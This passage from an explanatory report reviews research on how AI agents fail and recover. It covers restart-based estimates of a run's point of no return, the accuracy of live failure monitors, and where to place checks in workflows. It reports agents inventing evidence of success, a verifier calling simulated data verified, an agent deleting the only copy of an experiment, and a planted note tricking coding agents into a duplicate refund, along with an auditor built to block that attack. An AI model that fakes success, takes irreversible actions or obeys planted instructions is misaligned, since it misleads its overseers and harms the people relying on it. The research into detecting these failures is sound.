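The medians may not hold for current agents. The seven models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, and the 21 combinations passed only 19% to 45% of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that timed out or crashed, which may have removed some of the runs in which agents struggled longest.

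Newer models still make wrong turns. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 169 phone tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 64%, but it recovered from only 56% to 58% of its wrong turns, the lowest share of any model. Perhaps it avoids the easy mistakes, so those it makes are harder to repair. Across all models, 51% of successful runs contained a wrong turn or a loop. These runs had at most 15 actions, so they can't show how long an error stays fixable in a longer task.

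### Noticing an error and acting on it

Errors are common in successful runs as well as failed ones. Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with a signal, however, the agent responded to at least one before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap may come from how they measured it, because a successful run never reaches the point where recovery is impossible and the agent therefore has more time to respond.

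Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In 24%, the agent mostly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after lock-in. In 26%, the agent made up evidence of success at some point, usually at or after lock-in. Someone who reads only the agent's closing message in such a run will not learn of the error.

Many errors also produce no signal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how agents cope with these in 1,920 trials on 24 tasks with six models. Kraishan made one tool call go wrong in each faulty trial. Three of the faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) returned an error message. The fourth returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% away from the true one.

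Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a planted fault, partly because the test environments produce errors of their own, so some of the problems reported in the wrong-value trials were probably about something else. Adding an instruction to check each result made no clear difference. Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. A language model scored the reactions and agreed with a human in 86% of the 92 trials that both scored.

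The false account number in the invoice workflow is a quiet fault of this kind, and probably harder to notice than most of Kraishan's. An agent may find it odd that a price has jumped by half, but a false account number looks as plausible as the real one.

Whether an agent notices and recovers from a mistake depends partly on feedback from the environment. In their 2,518 runs, Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents went on to fail the task in 69.5% of cases and never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%. When nothing had visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. In software engineering, agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests revealed the problem. On command-line tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The two sets of tasks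 may also differ in difficulty, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

Rahman and colleagues also searched all the runs, including the solved ones, for unsafe actions. They found 65, of which 75% were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room. The benchmark scored that run as solved, so a study limited to failed runs would not have examined it.

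### Evidence that nobody used

Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure in each of their 95 multi-agent runs. In the 88 runs taken from Who&When, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure surfaced a median of 5.5 steps later. The fault came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive in 37 runs, at the same step in 40, and later in 11. Often a false assumption was already in a plan or list of facts, and the decisive step only acted on it.

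The traces of 68 runs (72%) contained evidence against the error, and in 32 of these the evidence appeared before the error. Agents acted on the evidence in seven runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. In one run, a verification agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

In 29 runs (31%), an agent, tool or verifier flagged that something was wrong. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the corrupted state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

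Agents' responses to an error can work, but this sample contains only failed runs. A run in which the agents fully removed the error would probably have succeeded and so been excluded. Such recoveries are common in Zhao and colleagues' successful runs.

The labels are also uncertain, since the Claude model that wrote them reported high confidence for only 38 records. The step it chose was within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs, but this is only a rough test because the two labels are defined differently.

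### Which controls would have reached the error

A control is any measure that could prevent, catch or repair an error. For each run, the same model listed the controls that could have detected the error and accessed the affected state, and chose the most direct one.

| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 70 runs (74%) | 11 |
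| Task goals and limits fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Comparing beliefs with the environment before acting | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for ending stalled or looping runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Rules that block forbidden actions | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests of the result | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Protocol for coordination between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
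| Separation of trusted and untrusted data | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Snapshot and restore | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Wang, Wen and colleagues did not run any agents with these controls in place, so the table records judgments about what might have helped. The top figure is close to circular because 72% of runs contained unused evidence, and an independent judge that reads such evidence will by definition reach most of them. A real judge could overlook the evidence, as the agents did. Separating trusted from untrusted data scores low because the runs contain mostly accidental errors, and it would matter far more against a planted instruction.

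Snapshots score low because saving a state doesn't detect errors. The model separately judged whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough, assuming something else had found the error. It judged that this would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was faulty, and the restored agent would follow it again. In the other four, the error had also entered shared state that a local restore would not reach.

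Even these figures depend on what the agent would do on a second attempt. It might choose a better plan or repeat a mistake that the annotator expected it to avoid. Restoring an earlier state also would not undo any outside effects, but these runs had none.

### Answers that no agent wrote

Wang, Wen and colleagues noticed a recurring crash while reading the Magentic-One runs, then searched the raw text of all 184 Who&When runs for it, so their counts don't depend on the model's labels. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. None of the other 126 runs ended in such a crash.

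The benchmark's human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25 runs. Those agents may well have made mistakes before the crash, but the labels omit the crash that ended the run. The attribution scores on these 58 runs measure agreement with those labels. Developers can avoid this confusion by logging provider errors and recording which component wrote each answer.

### What a live monitor can detect

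Annotators can read a run to its end, but a live monitor has only the steps taken so far. Zhao and colleagues tested one by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asking whether the run had already passed lock-in. They used 2,659 openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. The monitor received either the task's name alone or the name and the main requirements.

When the monitor raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time. It missed most failures, though, as its recall shows:

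| Type of decisive error | Recall with task name only | Recall with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Missing knowledge or ability | 12% | 30% |
| All types | 18.2% | 28.8% |

The requirements helped most where the agent's behavior looked reasonable on its own. A monitor can't detect that an agent ignored an instruction unless the monitor was given that instruction. Even with the requirements, the median alarm came no earlier than lock-in, and the monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in. The 82% would also be lower in a workplace where most runs succeed, because false alarms would make up more of all alarms.

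A monitor can appear to detect failing runs when it only identifies difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks. An agent solved the first in nine of ten runs and the second in one of ten. A predictor that assigns a 10% risk of failure to every run of the first task and a 90% risk to every run of the second has an AUC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task its AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing, because it gives every run the same score.

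In two of their large collections of repeated runs, over 99.93% of the comparisons behind the overall AUC were between different tasks. Within a task, early monitors reached an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55. Prediction improved as runs went on, and in one collection the AUC rose from 0.51 after the first turn to 0.60 after the tenth. Prediction was worse for stronger models. In a comparison of 17 models, the AUC within a task was 0.83 for the weakest but below 0.50 for the two strongest. Zhao and colleagues' monitor may therefore do even worse on today's agents.

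Zhao and colleagues argue that their monitor relied on more than task difficulty, because it raised false alarms on only 2% to 3% of early openings from successful runs. But successful runs come disproportionately from easy tasks, so a monitor that responded only to difficulty would also flag few of them. Testing it on successful and failed attempts at the same task would be more convincing.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also estimated how accurate a monitor must be for early stopping to help. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget, with simulated monitors of varying accuracy. Stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's AUC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. That threshold applies when the goal is to save computation. A company that wants to prevent a wrong payment might accept a much weaker monitor if an alarm only delays the payment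 while someone checks it.

Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't give much earlier warning. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Halfway through, none of the measures they tried, including stated confidence, had an average AUC above 0.60. Stated confidence reached 0.85 at the final step, although some of that may again reflect the difficulty of the questions. Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal partly to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, agents did so at least once in 87% of runs, so their early confidence often concerned an approach they later dropped.

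Their experiments favored letting the agent finish and then using its final confidence rating to decide whether to start again. This suits research questions, where a wrong answer does no harm until someone uses it. In the invoice workflow, the agent would have to give that rating before the draft goes to the bank.

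## Finding the point of no return by restarting the run

Annotators can see from a recorded run that an agent never corrected an error, but not whether it would have corrected it on another attempt. Shen and colleagues test this by returning to a step of the failed run and letting the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the step's prefix value, the probability that this agent will finish the task from that point in its remaining steps.

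For a coding agent, the procedure works like this:

1. Start a fresh copy of the software project and rerun the recorded commands in order.
2. After each command, compare the output and the changed files with the original record. Fixed rules ignore harmless differences, such as timestamps. If anything else differs, drop the run from the study.
3. Save a snapshot every five steps up to step 50, and every ten steps after that.
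4. Restore a snapshot, give the agent the recorded messages up to that step, and let it carry on with a new random seed. The agent gets no hint that an earlier attempt failed.
5. Run the task's own tests on the result. Repeat from step 4.

The values form a curve. It starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and, for a failed run, ends at zero.

### Drops, cliffs and erosion

The value drop at a step is the value before the step minus the value after it. The step's responsibility share is its drop divided by the value at the start. Suppose a single agent handles a badly scanned invoice in four steps, and succeeds if its payment draft contains the right account number. With invented values, the calculation looks like this:

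| Step | Value afterward | Drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | | |
| 1. Opens the PDF | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 2. Reads the scan without enlarging it | 0.45 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 3. Writes down a number with two guessed digits | 0.10 | 0.35 | 70% |
| 4. Drafts the payment | 0 | 0.10 | 20% |

The shares always add up to 100% because the value has to fall from its starting level to zero. A step where the value rises gets a negative share, which marks a partial recovery. Shen and colleagues define the decisive step as the one with the largest drop, which here is step 3. This definition doesn't require anyone to imagine a correction, unlike the ones the attribution benchmarks use.

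A failure is a cliff if the largest drop makes up at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. The invoice run is a cliff because its largest drop makes up 70% of the loss. If the four drops had been 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, the largest would have made up only 30%, and the failure would have been erosion, with no single step responsible for most of it.

Measured values also rise and fall by chance, which would make most cliffs look like erosion. Shen and colleagues therefore fit the closest curve that never rises and calculate the concentration from it. On simulated curves with a known shape, they classified 92% correctly this way, compared with 49% using the raw values.

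### How many failed restarts are enough

Shen and colleagues place the point of no return at the earliest step from which the value stays at or below 0.15. They call the point certified only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% Wilson interval is below that threshold. If all n restarts fail, the upper end is z²/(n + z²), as in the canary tests. Here z is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only the upper end matters.

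- With 8 restarts: 2.71 / 10.71 = 0.25
- With 24 restarts: 2.71 / 26.71 = 0.10

Eight failures in a row are therefore too few to show that the run is past the point of no return. An agent with a one-in-four chance of success would fail eight times in a row about 10% of the time. Twenty-four failures in a row are enough, but one success in 24 restarts would raise the upper end of the interval above 0.15. An exact calculation gives slightly higher upper limits, 0.31 for eight failures and 0.12 for 24, but leads to the same conclusions.

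In the invoice example, the value after step 3 is 0.10, already below the threshold. But there is only an 8% chance (0.9²⁴) that all 24 restarts from there would fail, so certification usually wouldn't be possible until step 4.

A "point of no return" here can still leave up to a 15% chance of success, and the procedure doesn't test every later step with 24 restarts. In one run, Shen and colleagues certified step 76 as the point of no return, yet their fitted curve still drops by about 0.21 at step 98. At least one of those estimates must be wrong. Two other runs have their point of no return before the first step, although the agent had solved each task in two of eight earlier runs. For one of these tasks, 24 new runs all failed, so the earlier successes were probably luck.

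### Where the runs were lost

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real reported bugs in existing software projects. Shen and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 tasks, with at most 100 steps per run. It solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. A curve is informative only if the outcome varies, so they drew the failed runs from the 21 tasks with two to six successes. They then repeated the study with a smaller model.

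| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that solved the task | 68% | 34% |
| Failed runs with a curve | 47 | 60 |
| Average restarts per curve | 331 | 345 |
| Cliffs | 17 | 20 |
| Erosions | 30 | 40 |
| Median position of the decisive step | 28% of the run | 27% of the run |

For the main agent, about a third of the restarts went to testing every snapshot eight times. Another third went to locating the largest drop, with up to 32 restarts for the steps on either side of it.

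For the main agent, the point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step. The median gap was two steps for cliffs and 13 for erosions, where the agent often kept a small chance of success for a long time. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit. The agent only read something in about 81% of decisive steps, close to the 75% for all steps.

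In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 restarts from just after step 5 succeeded, but none of the 32 from just after step 6 did. Step 6 was a file search that changed nothing, so a classification by reversibility would put it in the safest class. But when it ran the search, the agent also wrote down a wrong idea about which part of the code was at fault, and kept following it. The project was undamaged, so another programmer could still have taken over and fixed the bug.

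Most decisive steps are less clear than this one. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it picked the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. It did better on cliffs (39% exact) than on erosions (22%), where it had to choose among several small drops.

### Judges' labels tested against restarts

Four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3) read the 47 failed runs and looked for the first mistake in each, following the instructions from Rahman and colleagues. Of their 188 answers, only seven named the decisive step, and 26 were "no mistake". Because the decisive step is uncertain, even a perfect judge might have matched it only about 28% of the time, but that would still be about 50 answers, far more than seven.

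Restarting the agent just before and just after each labeled step gives a more direct test. Shen and colleagues did this for 95 different steps. The measured success rate didn't drop at 64 of them, dropped by less than 0.2 at 27, and dropped by more at only four. With 16 restarts on each side, a true drop of 0.10 would show up as no drop about a third of the time, so some of the 64 steps may have done slight damage, but sampling noise can't explain why so few large drops appeared.

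However, the judges were looking for the first mistake, which may not be the point of no return because an agent can recover from it. A reasonable-looking search can reduce the agent's chance of success much more than a mistake it usually repairs. Rahman and colleagues' two annotators agreed well on where the first mistake was (a kappa of 0.73), but annotators can agree on a step that isn't the one where the agent lost its chance.

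The labels still contain some information. On average, the step a GPT-6 judge labeled and the steps immediately before and after it accounted for 16% of the lost value, compared with 4% around a random step. A human with a software-engineering background who labeled 30 of the runs did about as well, at 14%.

### What a restart gains

A developer could use the curve to decide when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the earliest step where a fresh start using only the remaining steps is at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They used the curves to calculate the expected success rate of several restart rules.

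| When to restart | Success on a random run | Success on failed runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.44 | 0 |
| Measured restart point | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Decisive step | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Certified point of no return | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5's label | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI o3's label | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

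Restarting at the measured point raises expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at any judge's label lowers it. On failed runs, shown in the last column, restarting at a GPT-6 judge's label works slightly better than restarting at the measured point. The GPT-6 labels lower success overall because both judges also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, and restarting discards those successes.

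The calculation assumes that the measured rule would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. Shen and colleagues couldn't test this assumption because they have no curves for successful runs. So for the GPT-6 judges, the comparison is better evidence that false alarms do a lot of harm than that the labels are in the wrong place. GPT-5.5 and o3 also did poorly on the failed runs, mostly because they chose late steps or found no mistake.

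Nobody could use the measured restart point in a live run, because finding it takes hundreds of restarts, and on these tasks one of them would probably have succeeded first. The measured point does show the most that an estimate needing less compute could gain.

Shen and colleagues also tested real restarts, making eight fresh runs for each of the 30 failed runs that had a restart point. The fresh runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. In 13 of the 30 cases, though, the restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same thing, and the fresh runs did no better (26% against 27%). In the other 17 cases, they succeeded 49% of the time, against 25% for continuing. Some of that gap may come from choosing steps where the estimate for continuing happened to be low, but the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain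 all of it.

### A different remedy moves the point

A prefix value depends on which agent continues, how many steps it has left, and which actions it is allowed to take. When Shen and colleagues gave the main agent its full 100 steps again in ten of the runs, the largest drop in value came later in four of them and earlier in none. For the smaller model, the drop came later in all ten. That model ran out of steps in 58% of its restarts, so a run counted as "lost" often just had too few steps left.

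Starting over can solve a task even after a run has passed its point of no return. In one run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, that point came at step 19, but seven of eight fresh runs solved the same task.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested the strongest possible remedy. They replayed 198 failed runs of another agent on SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct solution after every step, and ran the tests. Only 7.6% of the runs reached a state that the solution couldn't fix, whereas all 47 of Shen and colleagues' runs have a point of no return. The two results are compatible because an agent can leave a project repairable and still be unable to find the repair. If a run instead counts as unrecoverable once the solution can no longer be applied to the files, the share of unrecoverable runs rises to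 52.4%.

In simulated customer service, where the test is whether the correct actions can still produce the right database, the share was 11.1% of failures on one benchmark and 87.4% in the telecom part of another. Many agents had given up while the goal could still be achieved. By convention, the decisive step in such a run is the one where the agent gives up, which is usually the last. In parts of the first benchmark where these failures dominate, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures whose decisive step replay could confirm, the rule did no better than chance.

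Robot experiments show the effect of the remedy most clearly, because researchers can restore a simulated robot exactly. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models (VLAs), which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. It defines the recoverability horizon as the latest saved moment from which at least one permitted remedy has an estimated success probability of at least 0.5. In one set of 66 failed runs, the researchers compared a scripted recovery with letting the model continue. In the scripted recovery, the arm pauses, sometimes lowers and opens its gripper, and backs away before the model resumes control.

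| Permitted remedy | Failed runs that were recoverable at some point |
|---|---|
| Continue | 14 of 66 |
| Scripted recovery | 33 of 66 |
| Either | 34 of 66 |

In the 13 runs that were recoverable both ways, the script moved the horizon later by a median of 40 steps, out of a maximum of 220. But when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened the robot's control with random noise, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51 at one noise level, and from 51 to 41 out of 87 at a higher one.

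The chance of recovery doesn't always fall steadily. In 8 of 20 runs examined with more restarts, the chance of success under the script rose and fell by more than noise could explain. For example, a robot may have no good way to recover while a block is slipping from its grip, but have a better chance once the block has landed. In such a run, a single early test could wrongly suggest that the robot has passed the point of no return.

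They also calculated that a monitor whose only response is to reset the robot and start over could raise false alarms in only about 2% to 3% of successful runs before it used more resources than it saved, even if it recognized every failure immediately. The figure assumes that a reset uses as many resources as ten typical successful runs, and it applies to robots that failed in 11% to 14% of runs.

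Real monitors fall far short of that standard. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) placed the point of no return where the estimated chance of success stays at or below 0.1. At a sensitive setting, its monitor flagged 88% of failures before that point, but it also flagged 64% of successful runs. At a strict setting, it flagged 33% of failures before that point and 14% of successful runs.

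### Going back partway

Instead of continuing or starting over, an agent can return to an earlier point in the same run. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Recovery* with agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They restored failed runs to an earlier state and let the agent try again up to five times. Resuming partway succeeded more often than a full reset with the same number of attempts, whether the agent resumed one step before the error or at a random earlier step. The advantage was largest when the agent had few attempts. Presumably the steps it kept had already taken it past some of the places where it tends to fail.

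Agents rarely return to an earlier state on their own. When Bang and colleagues deliberately spoiled a state and let agents continue from it, the strongest openly available model restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions to restore a given state raised the recovery rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across models, so the agents had some ability to recover that they didn't use without being told to.

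An unreliable recovery can do more harm than no recovery. With recovery instructions, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on whole tasks rose from 38.8% to 41.6%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Both changes are small compared with the variation between repeated tests. After an imperfect recovery, an agent sometimes acted as if it were back in the earlier state when it wasn't. In one case, it scrolled down to look for a font even though the font menu was no longer on the screen.

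An agent's chance of success also depends on what it remembers. Shen and colleagues' restarted agents know nothing of the earlier failure. In Zhuang, Chen and colleagues' *AgentRewind* (2026), the agent decides when to go back and to which step, and keeps a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering assignments, agents that continued without rewinding stopped improving earliest, and agents that could rewind reached the highest success rate with both models tested. After each failed submission, the agents also learned the first requirement they had failed, feedback that would be unavailable in many real tasks.

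### Runs that nobody can restart

Shen and colleagues could rebuild 70 of 94 runs by replaying them. The other 24 diverged because a command printed something that changes every time, such as a random token. They dropped those runs instead of repairing them, since restarts from a slightly different state would measure a different history. Replay worked for 90% of the runs that had used up all their steps, but for only 60% of the longer runs that ended with a submission, so the curves may not represent all failures equally.

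The method also requires a lot of computation. Excluding the tests of judges' labels, a curve takes about 276 restarts, each of which may run for dozens of steps. A version with 147 restarts found the exact decisive step in 16% of simulations, compared with 28% for the full version. The evidence on language-model agents comes from two related models, one kind of agent software and one benchmark, so the split between cliffs and erosion could be quite different in office work.

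The method also needs an environment where the agent's actions have no real effects. Shen and colleagues ran their agents without network access. Because the procedure reruns every recorded command, replaying a run that had sent an email would send it again, and each continuation might send another. Measuring one curve for the invoice workflow against a real bank could trigger hundreds of payments. Zhuang and colleagues' software avoids the repeats by reading earlier results from a log, but it restores only the files in the agent's workspace and can't undo a network request. Bang and colleagues note that testers often can't reset a production website, and that two screens can look identical even when the underlying settings differ.

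A company would therefore need a simulated bank, mailbox and supplier register, and the curve would be only as accurate as the simulation. The company's definition of success would also have to rule out harmful side effects. If success requires that no confidential file leaves the company, the value falls to zero as soon as agent A emails out the price list, no matter how capable the agent that continues the run is.

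## Choosing where to put the checks

Restarting a run shows how late an agent can still recover. A company also has to decide which steps to check, because every check costs money and slows down legitimate work. The fault tree and the pass rates supply most of the numbers for that decision.

The aim is to minimize this total:

expected cost = Σ (path probability × miss rates of the checks on the path × damage) + cost of reviews + cost of false alarms

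The sum runs over all the paths to failure. A check's miss rate is the share of harmful cases that get past it. If a path has several checks, the path's overall miss rate is the product of theirs, where each should be measured on the cases that the earlier checks missed. A check that detects the harm but can't stop it before the commit has a miss rate of 100%.

### What each check saves

In the fault tree, the PDF path causes 14.4 losses in 10,000 invoices and the memory path causes 3.6. If each loss costs $5,000, the company loses $90,000. Suppose it can choose between two checks:

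- The summary check costs $1 and covers every summary. It catches 60% of the false numbers that come from PDFs, but it can't see a record that someone changes in memory afterward.
- The payment check costs $4 of an employee's time and covers only payments with new account details. There are 2,000 of these, assumed to include every harmful payment. It catches 80% of the harmful payments on both paths.

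| Checks | Losses left | Cost of losses | Cost of checks | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Summary check | 9.36 | $46,800 | $10,000 | $33,200 |
| Payment check | 3.6 | $18,000 | $8,000 | $64,000 |
| Both, with independent misses | 1.87 | $9,360 | $18,000 | $62,640 |
| Both, if the summary check catches nothing extra | 3.6 | $18,000 | $18,000 | $54,000 |

Once the payment check is in place, adding the summary check costs $10,000 and prevents only another $8,640 of losses. It prevents even less if both checks tend to miss the same cases.

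The payment check does so well because it covers so few payments. If the employee reviewed all 10,000, the check would cost $40,000 and save a net $32,000, slightly less than the summary check.

The table leaves out false alarms. About 20 of the 2,000 payments are harmful, including two that someone would have canceled anyway. If the employee wrongly holds 5% of the 1,980 harmless payments and each delay costs $50, false alarms add about $5,000. That doesn't change the ranking, but it could if losses were rarer.

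A check after settlement saves nothing unless the company can get the money back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* says such a check "records consent too late". It examined 63 public papers and documents on agents, and only six clearly showed where the checks were.

### Fixed intervals or triggers

The simplest schedule is a check every m steps. If an error stays fixable for w steps and the schedule starts at a random point, the chance that a check falls inside that window is w/m, capped at 1. The median window for Zhao and colleagues' coding agents was one step, so a check every five steps has a 20% chance of falling inside a window of that length. If each check detects 80% of the errors present when it runs, this schedule catches only 16% of such errors while they are still fixable.

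A check tied to an action runs at the right time whenever the harm can't happen without that action. The payment check works this way, but this kind of check is harder to set up for an agent with a command line.

Software can also learn when to check. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model operates the computer while two monitors read its recent reasoning and actions. One monitor hands control to a stronger model when the agent seems stuck. The other looks for milestones, such as a completed form, and has a stronger model compare the screen with what the user wanted. Checking every three, five or seven steps cost more than these triggered checks and worked about as well on desktop tasks but worse on web tasks. The goal was to finish tasks cheaply, so the results don't show how many harmful actions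 either approach would have stopped.

Exact timing seems to matter less when the agent can still undo its mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models, using about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. When the agent was reminded to check its work immediately after editing a file, accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 3.6 on SWE-bench Verified. When the reminder came a few turns later, accuracy rose by 3.8 and 3.1 points. Both reminders depended on an edit, so this comparison did not test a fixed schedule.

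### Checking just before an action takes effect

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies checks made just before an agent sends a message, changes a lasting record or delivers a result. In one of the paper's attacks, an agent reconciles a shop's refunds. The response to a legitimate refund includes a false note that an earlier refund never reached the customer. The agent confirms the order, amount and recipient against genuine records, then pays the customer another $3,612.59. It also finishes the rest of its work properly.

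They collected 479 successful attacks on Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, and paired each with a normal run of the same task. The runs contained 3,112 actions to audit, of which 1,140 advanced an attack. Their auditor, a language model combined with ordinary code, sees everything up to the pending action but not its result. It works in three stages:

1. List the sources the agent has read, which of them an attacker could have written, and what the user asked for.
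2. Divide the pending action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount. For each part, find the source of its value and the source that led the agent to choose it.
3. Block the action if a source that an attacker could have written changed a part in a way that matters, without support from the user's request. The source must also either give directions it has no authority to give or contradict other evidence.

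The table compares this auditor with ARGUS, the strongest alternative when both used Claude Sonnet 5. The ranges cover the two coding agents.

| Actions scored | Auditor | Attack actions blocked | Other actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | New auditor | 86% | 6–8% |
| All | ARGUS | 44–47% | 16–33% |
| Tool calls only | New auditor | 87–88% | 7% |
| Tool calls only | ARGUS | 75–78% | 20–48% |

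The comparison on tool calls is fairer because ARGUS gives no verdict on final messages, which the scoring counts as allowed. The choice of model also matters. With GPT-5.5, the new auditor blocked 89% of attack actions in Claude Code runs but only 68% in Codex runs, and blocked 14% to 22% of other actions.

Blocking every action that an attacker's text could have influenced would have stopped 84% to 100% of the legitimate actions. Taint labels raise so many alarms for the same reason. The new auditor avoids most of this problem by judging how the agent used each source, but those judgments can be wrong.

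Even a 7% false-block rate is high when attacks are rare. If these rates held for the 2,000 payments with new account details, the auditor would block about 17 harmful payments and 139 legitimate ones. The company should therefore send blocked payments to a person instead of canceling them.

Liu and colleagues tested their auditor on recorded runs. In about 88% of the attacked runs, the first action it blocked with Claude Sonnet 5 was one that advanced the attack. The test doesn't show what an agent would have done after being blocked. It might have abandoned the refund or looked for another way to pay it.

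### When an earlier check is worth more

A late check covers every path that leads to the action, and it doesn't flag errors that have already stopped propagating. In the invoice example, 40 false summaries lead to only 14.4 losses, so most of the errors the summary check finds would have done no harm.

But an early check makes repair easier. If a check finds the false number in the summary, agent A can read the PDF again and the supplier still gets paid. If the payment check finds it, someone has to work out where the number came from and start again. The payment check stops about 16 payments, so the summary check would be the better choice if fixing each one cost more than roughly $1,900. Errors can also become harder to recognize as they move through a workflow. Singh and Pawar found this with financial analyses.

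A late check misses mistakes that never involve an action it covers. A support agent might skip a required diagnostic step and give the customer the wrong instructions without changing any record. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) shows that a check tied to certain actions is sufficient only if the agent's first departure from the rules always happens at one of those actions. The paper compares such a check with a guide that tracks the required steps each time the customer writes. The table shows the share of simulated customer-service tasks that GPT-5.4 solved in all four attempts.

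| Tasks | No check | Check before changing a record | Guide at every customer message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |

In telecom, 54% of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two domains. The late check did best where the danger was a forbidden action. It succeeded on every airline task in which the agent had to refuse a change, while the guide succeeded on 92% of them.

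The telecom result is weaker evidence for early checks than it looks. Kang and colleagues also tried a verifier that ran at the same moments as the guide but had only the written policy, not the guide's map of the required steps. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, this verifier reached 35%, compared with 32.5% for the late check and 67.5% for the full guide. Most of the guide's improvement therefore came from the map, which also tells the agent what to do next.

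A check can also come too late for repair even if nothing irreversible has happened. Zhang and colleagues had their software block an agent from finishing and instruct it to keep working. This raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Terminal-Bench and 4.1 on SWE-bench. When the block came earlier, leaving more time for corrections, the gains were 6.0 and 6.2 points. In one run, a separate reviewer confirmed a real fault, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before it could fix the problem.

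The earliest option is to check the whole plan before the agent acts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of verification methods, notes that this requires a complete plan. CaMeL has one, but an agent that chooses each step after seeing the previous result does not.

Late checks work best when many paths lead to a few actions that can't be undone. Early checks are better when one error affects many later steps, when rework is expensive, or when the mistake leaves no final action to inspect. A company that needs both should measure what the second check adds to the first, as in the invoice table.

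### Who should check, and what they should see

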